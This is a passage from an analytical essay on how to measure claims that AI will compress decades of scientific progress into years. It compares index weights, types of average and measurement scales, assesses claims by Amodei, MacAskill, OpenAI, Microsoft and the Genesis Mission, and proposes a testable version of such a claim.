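In an index for science, years would replace models, and measures such as crop yields, survival rates and solved problems would replace tests. The weights would reflect how closely each measure moved with the others, which has little to do with its importance. A cure for malaria might save millions of lives but hardly affect the index if no other measure rose at the same time. Including ten measures of computing and one of medicine would tend to produce an index of computing, which is the problem of field boundaries again.

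A strong common factor would also be easy to find by accident. Almost any two measures that rise for fifty years are closely correlated, even if they are unrelated. A better test would be whether years of unusually fast progress in one field also tend to be fast in the rest.

Even if fields progressed together in the past, the method would fail if they diverged. Suppose a mathematics test and a biology test are equally difficult, both with a slope of 1, and a specialised model scores 88% on the first and 27% on the second. A single capability figure implies the same score on both tests, and the best compromise, about 58%, is wrong by about 30 points on each. A general model that scores 58% on both would get the same capability figure, although the two models are good at very different things.

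Something similar would happen if AI made mathematics advance quickly while medicine advanced slowly. Statisticians could add a second factor, so that one perhaps covered fields that depend on thought and the other covered fields that depend on experiments. This might describe science quite well, but it would give two rates instead of one.

### Is there a rate to find?

One view is that science has a single rate of progress, which existing measures capture imperfectly, much as early thermometers captured temperature. Strong evidence for a common factor would support this view, as would valuations that everybody shared and that didn't change as knowledge grew. Compression claims tend to weaken the case for a common factor, because they predict that fields' rates of progress will diverge.

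On a more modest view, a rate exists only relative to a purpose. Pensioners and students can face different inflation rates without either figure being wrong. Similarly, science could have sped up fivefold for someone who wants cures and twelvefold for someone who wants theorems. Kuhn's argument about theories fits this view well. The danger is that people may choose a purpose because they like the number it gives.

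A rate of progress for a single field is itself a total. A rate for physics, for example, depends on how somebody combines theory with experiment. Sceptics might accept the rates of separate fields as real and dismiss any total as a convenience, but to be consistent they would have to give up the rates of fields as well and talk only about single quantities such as chip density. The purpose-relative view seems the easiest to defend, since it applies equally to fields and to science as a whole.

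Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, at first seem to believe in a single rate. They conclude that scientific progress has slowed, citing evidence from productivity, patents, crop yields, life expectancy and computer chips. American life expectancy rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century, but by only 1.8 per decade since 1950. Total factor productivity grew by well over 2% a year between 1919 and 1948, and by well below 1% after the 2008 financial crisis. The time between generations of chips may have lengthened from two years to four.

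Each of these three measures has fallen to roughly half its earlier pace, so any average of them would also be about half. Cowen and Southwood therefore don't need an index to reach this conclusion. The comparison is loose because the baselines come from different periods, but all three measures have clearly fallen.

Totals give a different picture from figures per person. World output has been growing by 3% to 4% a year, probably faster than in any earlier century, and a new invention now reaches far more people. Cowen and Southwood think such totals deserve some weight in a description of progress. Once totals are included, the measures conflict, and the overall answer "likely depends on how we weight" them against the figures per person.

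They are also cautious about TFP, which they call probably the best of the narrowly economic measures, because it can miss real advances. If a new painkiller allows more people to work, for example, the statistics record more labour, not better technology. They end by suggesting a model "with dual features", some positive and some negative, instead of a single judgment on whether progress is rising or falling. Despite their headline conclusion, this puts them closest to the purpose-relative view. However, the choice they discuss is between per-person figures and totals, and they don't propose weights for different fields.

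### Dominance

People who can't agree on an index can still agree on some comparisons. One period dominates another if at least one field advanced faster in it and no field advanced more slowly. In the five-field example, the AI decade dominates an ordinary one, since four fields have sped up and particle physics has continued at the same pace. Anyone whose index rises whenever any field speeds up must therefore accept that science has sped up, whatever weights they prefer.

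However, dominance often gives no answer. If particle physics slowed to 0.9 times its baseline rate, neither decade would dominate the other, even if mathematics moved 50 times as fast. This becomes more likely as more fields are included. If every field were equally likely to speed up or slow down, independently of the rest, five fields would all move in the same direction one time in 16, and twenty fields about one time in 524,000.

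Dominance also shows little about the size of the speed-up. It can show that every field has sped up by at least some multiple, but that multiple can't exceed the speed-up of the field that sped up least. For the five fields that limit is 1, meaning no speed-up at all, which leaves out almost everything interesting about the decade.

### A range instead of a number

Another option is to calculate the index with every set of weights that seems reasonable and report the lowest and highest results. If every possible weight is allowed, the range for the five fields runs from 1 to 50, which the rule about averages already tells us. The range narrows if people can rule some weights out. The table uses only the five sets of weights from earlier, based on equal shares, spending, researchers, citations and importance to other fields.

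| Kind of average | Lowest speed-up | Weights that give it | Highest speed-up | Weights that give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.8 | Spending | 20.7 | Importance to other fields |
| Geometric | 3.2 | Spending | 11.1 | Importance to other fields |
| Harmonic | 2.3 | Citations | 4.9 | Importance to other fields |

Under all fifteen combinations of weights and averages, science has at least doubled its pace but sped up less than 25 times. The tenfold claim holds under three of the fifteen. This doesn't make it 20% likely to be true, because the combinations aren't equally likely outcomes of an experiment. Blending the five sets of weights wouldn't widen the range, because for each kind of average, any blend gives a result between the lowest and highest that the five sets give.

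The range depends on which weights are allowed. A long list makes it too wide to be useful, but shortening the list may decide the answer in advance. Excluding the weights based on importance to other fields, for example, would leave the tenfold claim true only for the arithmetic mean with equal weights.

Ranges can also mislead when people compare two periods. Suppose mathematics and medicine speed up by factors of 50 and 2 in one decade, and by factors of 40 and 1 in another. Across all possible weights, the combined speedup ranges from 2 to 50 in the first decade and from 1 to 40 in the second. These ranges largely overlap, yet the first decade is ahead whenever both decades use the same weights. A comparison should therefore apply the same weights to both decades and check whether their order changes as the weights vary.

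### An index for each purpose

The remaining option is to publish several indexes and state what each is for. An index's purpose can determine which type of mean to use as well as the weights. With equal weights, a research council adding up its fields' baseline years would report the arithmetic mean of 15.6, while a government planning a project that needs the five fields in sequence would report the harmonic mean of 2.8. Both figures are correct, but each would be of little use to the other organisation.

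An obvious drawback of using a separate index for each purpose is that science would have no headline figure, so a claim about "a century of progress" would be neither true nor false until someone named a purpose. People with the same purpose may still disagree about weights, so each index might need its own range. For example, two patients who both want cures can disagree about how much basic biology contributes to them.

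Having several indexes also makes it easier for people to publish whichever one suits them. A company that sells AI for mathematics could publish the research council's 15.6, and a critic could publish the government's 2.8. Readers could trust either figure more if its publisher had announced the purpose, weights and type of average before measuring the speed-ups.

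## Would today's claims of compressed progress count as met?

None of the best-known compression claims comes with a purpose, a set of weights and a type of average. Most also lack a precise baseline, and two have changed scope between announcements.

### The wording of the claims

Amodei predicts that AI will compress "the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. The speed-up could therefore be anywhere from 5 times (50 years in 10) to 20 times (100 years in 5). Amodei probably has about 10 times in mind, because the prediction is based on the argument that major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often. For neuroscience alone, Amodei writes of 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is a speed-up of at least 10 times.

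The period starts when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. To date the start of the period, someone would have to decide when a system had met all these conditions.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten and 100 years in one are both 100-fold speed-ups. The difference matters because biologists have to repeat experiments a certain number of times, and each round takes a while however clever the planner is. A long period leaves room for those rounds, but a single year may not. A claim therefore needs to state its period as well as its speed-up.

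The claim of a century in a decade also has several versions. The abstract of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* refers to a century of technological progress "over just a few years", a 25-fold speed-up if "a few" means four. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that the paper's bar is at least a century of progress in a decade, and that the true figure might be as high as 1,000 years. The decade begins soon after AI contributes as much research effort as human scientists, possibly with a lag of a few years.

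MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Their list of the last century's achievements includes penicillin and digital computers, but also existentialism and second-wave feminism. But they then define a century of progress by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which would hardly reflect existentialism.

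OpenAI has a more modest aim. OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), a summary of a company event, says the aim is to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", a fivefold speed-up, but doesn't name any fields or measure. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, quotes Kevin Weil, then the company's vice-president for science, putting it conditionally: "if we can do the next 25 years of science" in only five. Weil no longer held that job by June 2026, according to the introduction to his *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (2026), posted that month.

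Microsoft's claim covers fewer fields over a longer period. In *Azure Quantum Elements aims to compress 250 years of chemistry*, chief executive Satya Nadella sets the goal of fitting "the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science progress" into the next 25. A later Microsoft announcement, *Empowering every scientist with AI-augmented scientific discovery*, limits the 250 years to chemistry and again says "the next 25" years, so the deadline has either moved back or become unclear.

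The American government's Genesis Mission, which connects national laboratories, supercomputers and AI systems, promises the smallest speed-up. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the mission will "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". The department's website for the mission, *Genesis Mission*, applies the doubling to "research and innovation". In June 2026 the mission's director, Darío Gil, applied it to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

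Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the speed of science, because productivity is output per unit of input. If it doubled while the government and companies halved their research spending, science would move no faster. Even with spending unchanged, if productivity rises by a constant percentage each year and reaches double after ten years, the decade brings about 14 baseline years of progress. It would bring 20 only if productivity doubled on the first day. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, urges Congress to require clarity about the mission's concrete goals and urges the department to offer quantifiable outcomes.

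The largest and most recent claim comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In December 2026 he said that one year of research with AI might achieve as much as 100 to 1,000 years normally would, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. He added that a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval. Even the low end of his range equals the pace Amodei doubted, a hundred years of progress in one, although Amodei was writing about biology and Altman was talking about science in general.

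| Claim | Speed-up | Fields | Baseline | Scale | Weights | Average | Discovery or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100 years in 5–10 | 5 to 20 | Biology and medicine | Future work by unaided humans | Open | Open | Open | Both |
| A century in a decade | 10 or more | All technology and ideas | TFP growth of 1.25% a year | Percentages | Open | "Average", kind not stated | Mainly use, if TFP is the measure |
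| 25 years in 5 | 5 | "Science" | The next 25 years | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| 250 years in 25 | 10 | Chemistry, with or without materials science | The next 250 years | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Doubling in a decade | 2 at the end | American science, engineering or R&D | Open, presumably today's productivity | Open | Open | Open | Both, as "productivity and impact" |
| 100–1,000 years in 1 | 100 to 1,000 | "Science" | Open | Open | Open | Open | Discovery |

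Nobody gives weights for fields, and few people distinguish discovery from use, though the distinction could decide several of these claims. If chemists find a drug in 2027 but patients can't take it until 2034, a five-year claim starting in 2027 may be met for discovery but not for use. Amodei clearly expects use, since he predicts the elimination of most cancer and allows about a year to get a very effective drug through trials and approval.

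### Two of Amodei's own examples

Amodei gives enough detail about two outcomes to show how much the missing scale matters. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and Amodei thinks AI could bring a fall of 95% or more. A 95% fall would take 148 years if the rate fell each year by 2% of the previous year's level, but less than 48 years if it fell each year by 2% of its starting level.

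The other outcome is a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. Amodei calls this "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. At the same percentage growth rate, another doubling would take about 110 years. It would take about 214 years if life expectancy kept rising by 35 years per century, because it would have to rise by 75.

| Outcome achieved in ten years | Speed-up, in percentages | Speed-up, in amounts |
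|---|---|---|
| 95% fall in cancer deaths | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Lifespan of 150 | 11.0 | 21.4 |

Switching from percentages to amounts cuts the cancer result to a third and doubles the lifespan result. In amounts, nearly eliminating cancer in a decade would count as just under 50 years of progress, Amodei's lowest figure, which surely isn't what Amodei intended. Agreeing on one scale for all of biology would not be enough, because the baselines are so different. Adding years of life at the twentieth century's pace for another century would raise life expectancy to 110, while cutting cancer deaths by 2% a year for a century would still leave 13% of them.

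### One field is still many

Even a claim limited to biology or chemistry requires weighting progress in different parts of that field, as the claims' own figures show.

The tenfold rate in Amodei's argument applies to a small group of discoveries, mostly tools such as gene editing and better microscopes. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one of these a year and that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. If they drive exactly half, and come ten times as often while everything else continues at its old pace, biology's speed-up is 5.5 by the arithmetic mean, 3.2 by the geometric mean and 1.8 by the harmonic mean. Only the arithmetic mean falls within the range of 5 to 20. Amodei would reply that everything else in biology mostly follows from these discoveries, so it would speed up too. That may be right, but the claim then depends on an assumption about how the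 parts of biology fit together.

Chemistry has an even wider spread. According to Microsoft, its system can speed up certain chemistry simulations by 500,000 times. The same announcement quotes a researcher at the chemicals company Johnson Matthey, whose team ran some quantum chemistry calculations twice as fast by moving them to Microsoft's computers. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the two speed-ups is about 250,000, the geometric mean is 1,000 and the harmonic mean is 4. Both original figures are for calculations, and chemists still have to make the molecules, so none of these means is a speed-up for chemistry. Testing the tenfold claim would require combining figures like these with others from the laboratory.

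At OpenAI's event, the physicist Brian Spears described a similar contrast in fusion research. In a few hours with an AI model, he reached a point in a simulation problem that should have taken months to reach. The result, described in the model's output as "toy but useful", was a starting point for simulations that need much more computing. Spears's laboratory also runs the world's largest laser, where researchers worked for well over a decade before they first got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the laser put in.

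A field also contains stages. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and model the productivity of science as the product of its productivity at each stage:

productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

If the productivities of the stages are multiplied together and AI makes only the design stage ten times more productive, the whole becomes ten times more productive. Under the project-time formula that Hebenstreit and colleagues used for biomedicine, making design ten times faster speeds up a project of four equally long stages by only 1.3 times. The product captures the fact that better designs can make every later test worth more, while the project-time formula counts only the time saved. A claim about progress in "biology" or "chemistry" could refer to either measure.

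Narrowing the field further eventually helps, but it makes the claim less interesting. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that even after a decade of very fast progress we might not know what makes a good diet, because an ideal trial would follow people for 70 years. "Medicine" covers both that question and drug design. A claim about a single quantity, such as deaths from one cancer in one country, needs no weights, but few people would call it a claim about scientific progress.

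### The verdict for the five fields

The five-field example shows which sizes of claim would count as met regardless of these choices. A threshold of 2 represents the Genesis Mission's doubling, read generously as a doubling for the whole decade, 5 represents OpenAI's aim and the bottom of Amodei's range, and 10 represents Microsoft's goal and the claim of a century's progress in a decade. The speed-ups are invented, so the table tests the thresholds and not the real claims. They are again 50 for mathematics, 20 for computer science, 5 for materials science, 2 for biomedicine and 1 for particle physics. The spending weights give biomedicine 55% and mathematics 2%.

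| Weights | Average | Overall speed-up | At least 2? | At least 5? | At least 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Arithmetic | 15.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal | Geometric | 6.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal | Harmonic | 2.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Equal | Minimum | 1 | No | No | No |
| Spending | Arithmetic | 5.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spending | Geometric | 3.2 | Yes | No | No |
| Spending | Harmonic | 2.4 | Yes | No | No |
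| Spending | Minimum | 1 | No | No | No |

The twofold claim holds in six of the eight rows, the fivefold claim in three and the tenfold claim in one. The twofold claim fails only if we require every field to speed up. The tenfold claim holds only if the index uses both the mean that favours fast fields most and weights that count mathematics as much as biomedicine.

All of these figures take the speed-ups as given, but each speed-up depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose that progress in every field normally grows by 1.25% a year, and that the speed-ups are based on percentage growth. Mathematics, with 500 baseline years of progress, then ends the decade at 498 times its starting level, and particle physics ends at 1.13 times. If we instead measure the amounts added, with this year's normal gain as the unit, the speed-ups become about 3,979 for mathematics, 88 for computer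 science, 6.9 for materials science, 2.3 for biomedicine and 1.1 for particle physics.

The next table shows how many combinations pass on each scale. It uses all four averages and the five sets of weights from earlier. It also includes a threshold of 100, the bottom of Altman's range.

| Speed-up needed | Combinations that pass, in percentages | Combinations that pass, in amounts added |
|---|---|---|
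| 2 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 5 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 10 | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 100 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

On both scales, the twofold claim fails only if the index takes the minimum. A hundredfold claim cannot be met when progress is measured in percentages, because no average can exceed 50, the figure for the fastest field. When progress is measured in amounts added, the claim is met with the arithmetic mean under every set of weights except spending, which gives 94. So even a claim as large as Altman's could count as met in a decade when biomedicine only doubled its pace.

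### Which choices matter most?

We can compare the choices by changing one at a time, starting from equal weights, the arithmetic mean and percentages, which together give 15.6.

| What changes | Range of results | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: percentages or amounts added | 15.6 to 815 | 52 |
| Kind of average: arithmetic mean to minimum | 1 to 15.6 | 16 |
| Weights: the five sets | 5.8 to 20.7 | 3.6 |
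| Field boundaries: biomedicine or mathematics split into five | 9.6 to 30.9 | 3.2 |
| Drag from slow fields: an elasticity of 1 or 0.5 | 6.3 to 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Baseline for mathematics: as given or four times as high | 8.1 to 15.6 | 1.9 |

The row on slow fields combines the fields' levels, as the economists' models of bottlenecks do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the five fields together grow 2.2-fold over the decade, which is equivalent to 63 baseline years instead of 156. Every choice in the table except the scale can push the result below 10.

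This ranking depends on the starting point. With an equal-weight arithmetic mean, the scale matters most because one field can dominate the result, and mathematics alone supplies 796 of the 815. If we start from the harmonic mean with spending weights, changing the scale only moves the result from 2.4 to 2.7. The kind of average then matters most, with results from 1 to 5.8, followed by the weights, with results from 2.3 to 4.9. Splitting a field makes no difference, as long as its spending is divided among its parts. People who disagree about a claim should therefore agree on the kind of average before they spend much time on the scale.

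The range for the baseline is probably too narrow, since only mathematics changes in that row. If every field's baseline should have been twice as high, every speed-up and every average would halve, and that alone could make a tenfold claim about all of science fail.

### What can anyone judge today?

No claim with a fixed deadline has reached it. OpenAI's five years, counted from Weil's statement, run until February 2031, and the Genesis Mission's decade runs until November 2035. Amodei's period, like MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade, starts only when AI reaches a certain ability. If both started at the end of 2026, nobody could call either claim a failure before the end of 2036.

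*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 600 scientists for Google, provides the broadest recent evidence on whether science is on course. On average, the scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. If they work 40 hours a week, they now do 40 hours' work in 33, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. That is far short of a doubling, and it relies on the scientists' own estimates of their time. It also measures work rather than progress. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so some of the extra work hasn't yet become knowledge.

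Until the department chooses a measure of research output, nobody can say whether American research is 5% or 50% of the way to the Genesis Mission's goal of doubling productivity. Governments already publish figures for research spending, which could supply the input side. In other respects, this claim seems the easiest to judge, because the increase is small, covers one country and has a fixed deadline.

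The claim of a century's progress in a decade will be easier to judge once the decade starts, because economists already publish estimates of TFP, and a century of growth at MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline of 1.25% a year would multiply TFP by 3.46. Using TFP also makes the claim comparable with sceptics' forecasts. Agrawal and colleagues quote an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.55% over ten years. At the 1.25% baseline, that is a little over five months of progress, so the decade would bring about 10.4 years' worth instead of 100. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI changes the process of science, which he considers unlikely within ten years, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is almost entirely about it. But a test based on TFP would measure the economy, so the claim would fail if mathematicians proved a century's worth of theorems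 and no company used them.

Current evidence comes closest to settling a narrow claim about mathematics. OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. If mathematicians would have solved no more than 22 problems anyway, which seems likely, adding those to the 90 gives a speed-up of at least 5. The speed-up is at least 10 if they would have solved no more than ten, which is plausible but less certain. Neither figure applies to mathematics as a whole.

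There isn't enough evidence for even a provisional verdict on Amodei's claim about biology, Microsoft's about chemistry or OpenAI's about all of science. Researchers have timed many single tasks in biology and chemistry, but nobody has compared either field's overall progress with what unaided scientists would have achieved. Altman's claim has no start date, baseline or measure, so it isn't yet clear what evidence would count against it.

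### A claim that could fail

To be testable, the claim that a decade will bring a century of progress needs answers to all of these questions before the decade begins. A testable version could read as follows.

The claim is that science will make at least 100 baseline years of progress from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036. "Science" means mathematics, computer science, materials science, biomedicine and particle physics. Before the start, a named panel for each field publishes a list of 100 milestones, with dates running from 2027 to 2226. Each date is the year in which the panel expects researchers would have reached the milestone if AI had not improved since the end of 2019. In biomedicine, half of the milestones are discoveries and half are treatments that patients can get. In the other fields, every milestone is a published result that independent experts have checked. At the end,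 a field's score is the largest number of years, up to 200, for which researchers have reached at least half of the milestones dated within that many years of the start. If a panel can't reach a verdict, its field scores 10. Each field's weight is fixed at its share of world research spending in 2026, and if anyone later divides a field, its parts share its weight. The claim fails if the weighted arithmetic mean of the five scores is below 100.

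The panels' dates compare each field with where it would have been without better AI, so no separate scale is needed. Because the index is an arithmetic mean with fixed weights, a slow field lowers the total in proportion to its weight but doesn't limit what the others contribute.

Under this wording, the dates for 2150 and later would be little more than guesses, and panels could make a claim easier or harder to meet by choosing cautious or ambitious milestones. The 200-year limit also affects the result. In the five-field example, it cuts mathematics from 500 baseline years to 200, which lowers the result from 58 years to 52 with spending weights and from 156 to 96 with equal weights. With equal weights, a claim that had passed comfortably would narrowly fail.

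A supporter of the claim might reasonably object to the spending weights, which give mathematics only 2%, but should do so before the decade starts. Agreeing on the rules early lets each side see what the other's preferred rule would do, though it doesn't make either side impartial, because both already expect mathematics to advance faster than medicine. A critic who accepts equal weights, for example, could ask for a threshold of 200 years in return.

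Once the results are in, neither side has any reason to compromise. The five sets of weights, four averages and two scales make 40 combinations, and the tenfold claim passes under 10 and fails under 30. People can defend most of these combinations with respectable arguments, for example that money shows what society values, or that a patient needs every step of a treatment to work. The claimants also have something to gain from the choice of combination. Agrawal and colleagues think it reasonable to discount the forecasts of AI companies' chief executives, partly because optimistic timelines help them raise money. Critics may have reputations to protect. In 2037, correct arithmetic could give a supporter 156 years of scientific progress and a critic 24.
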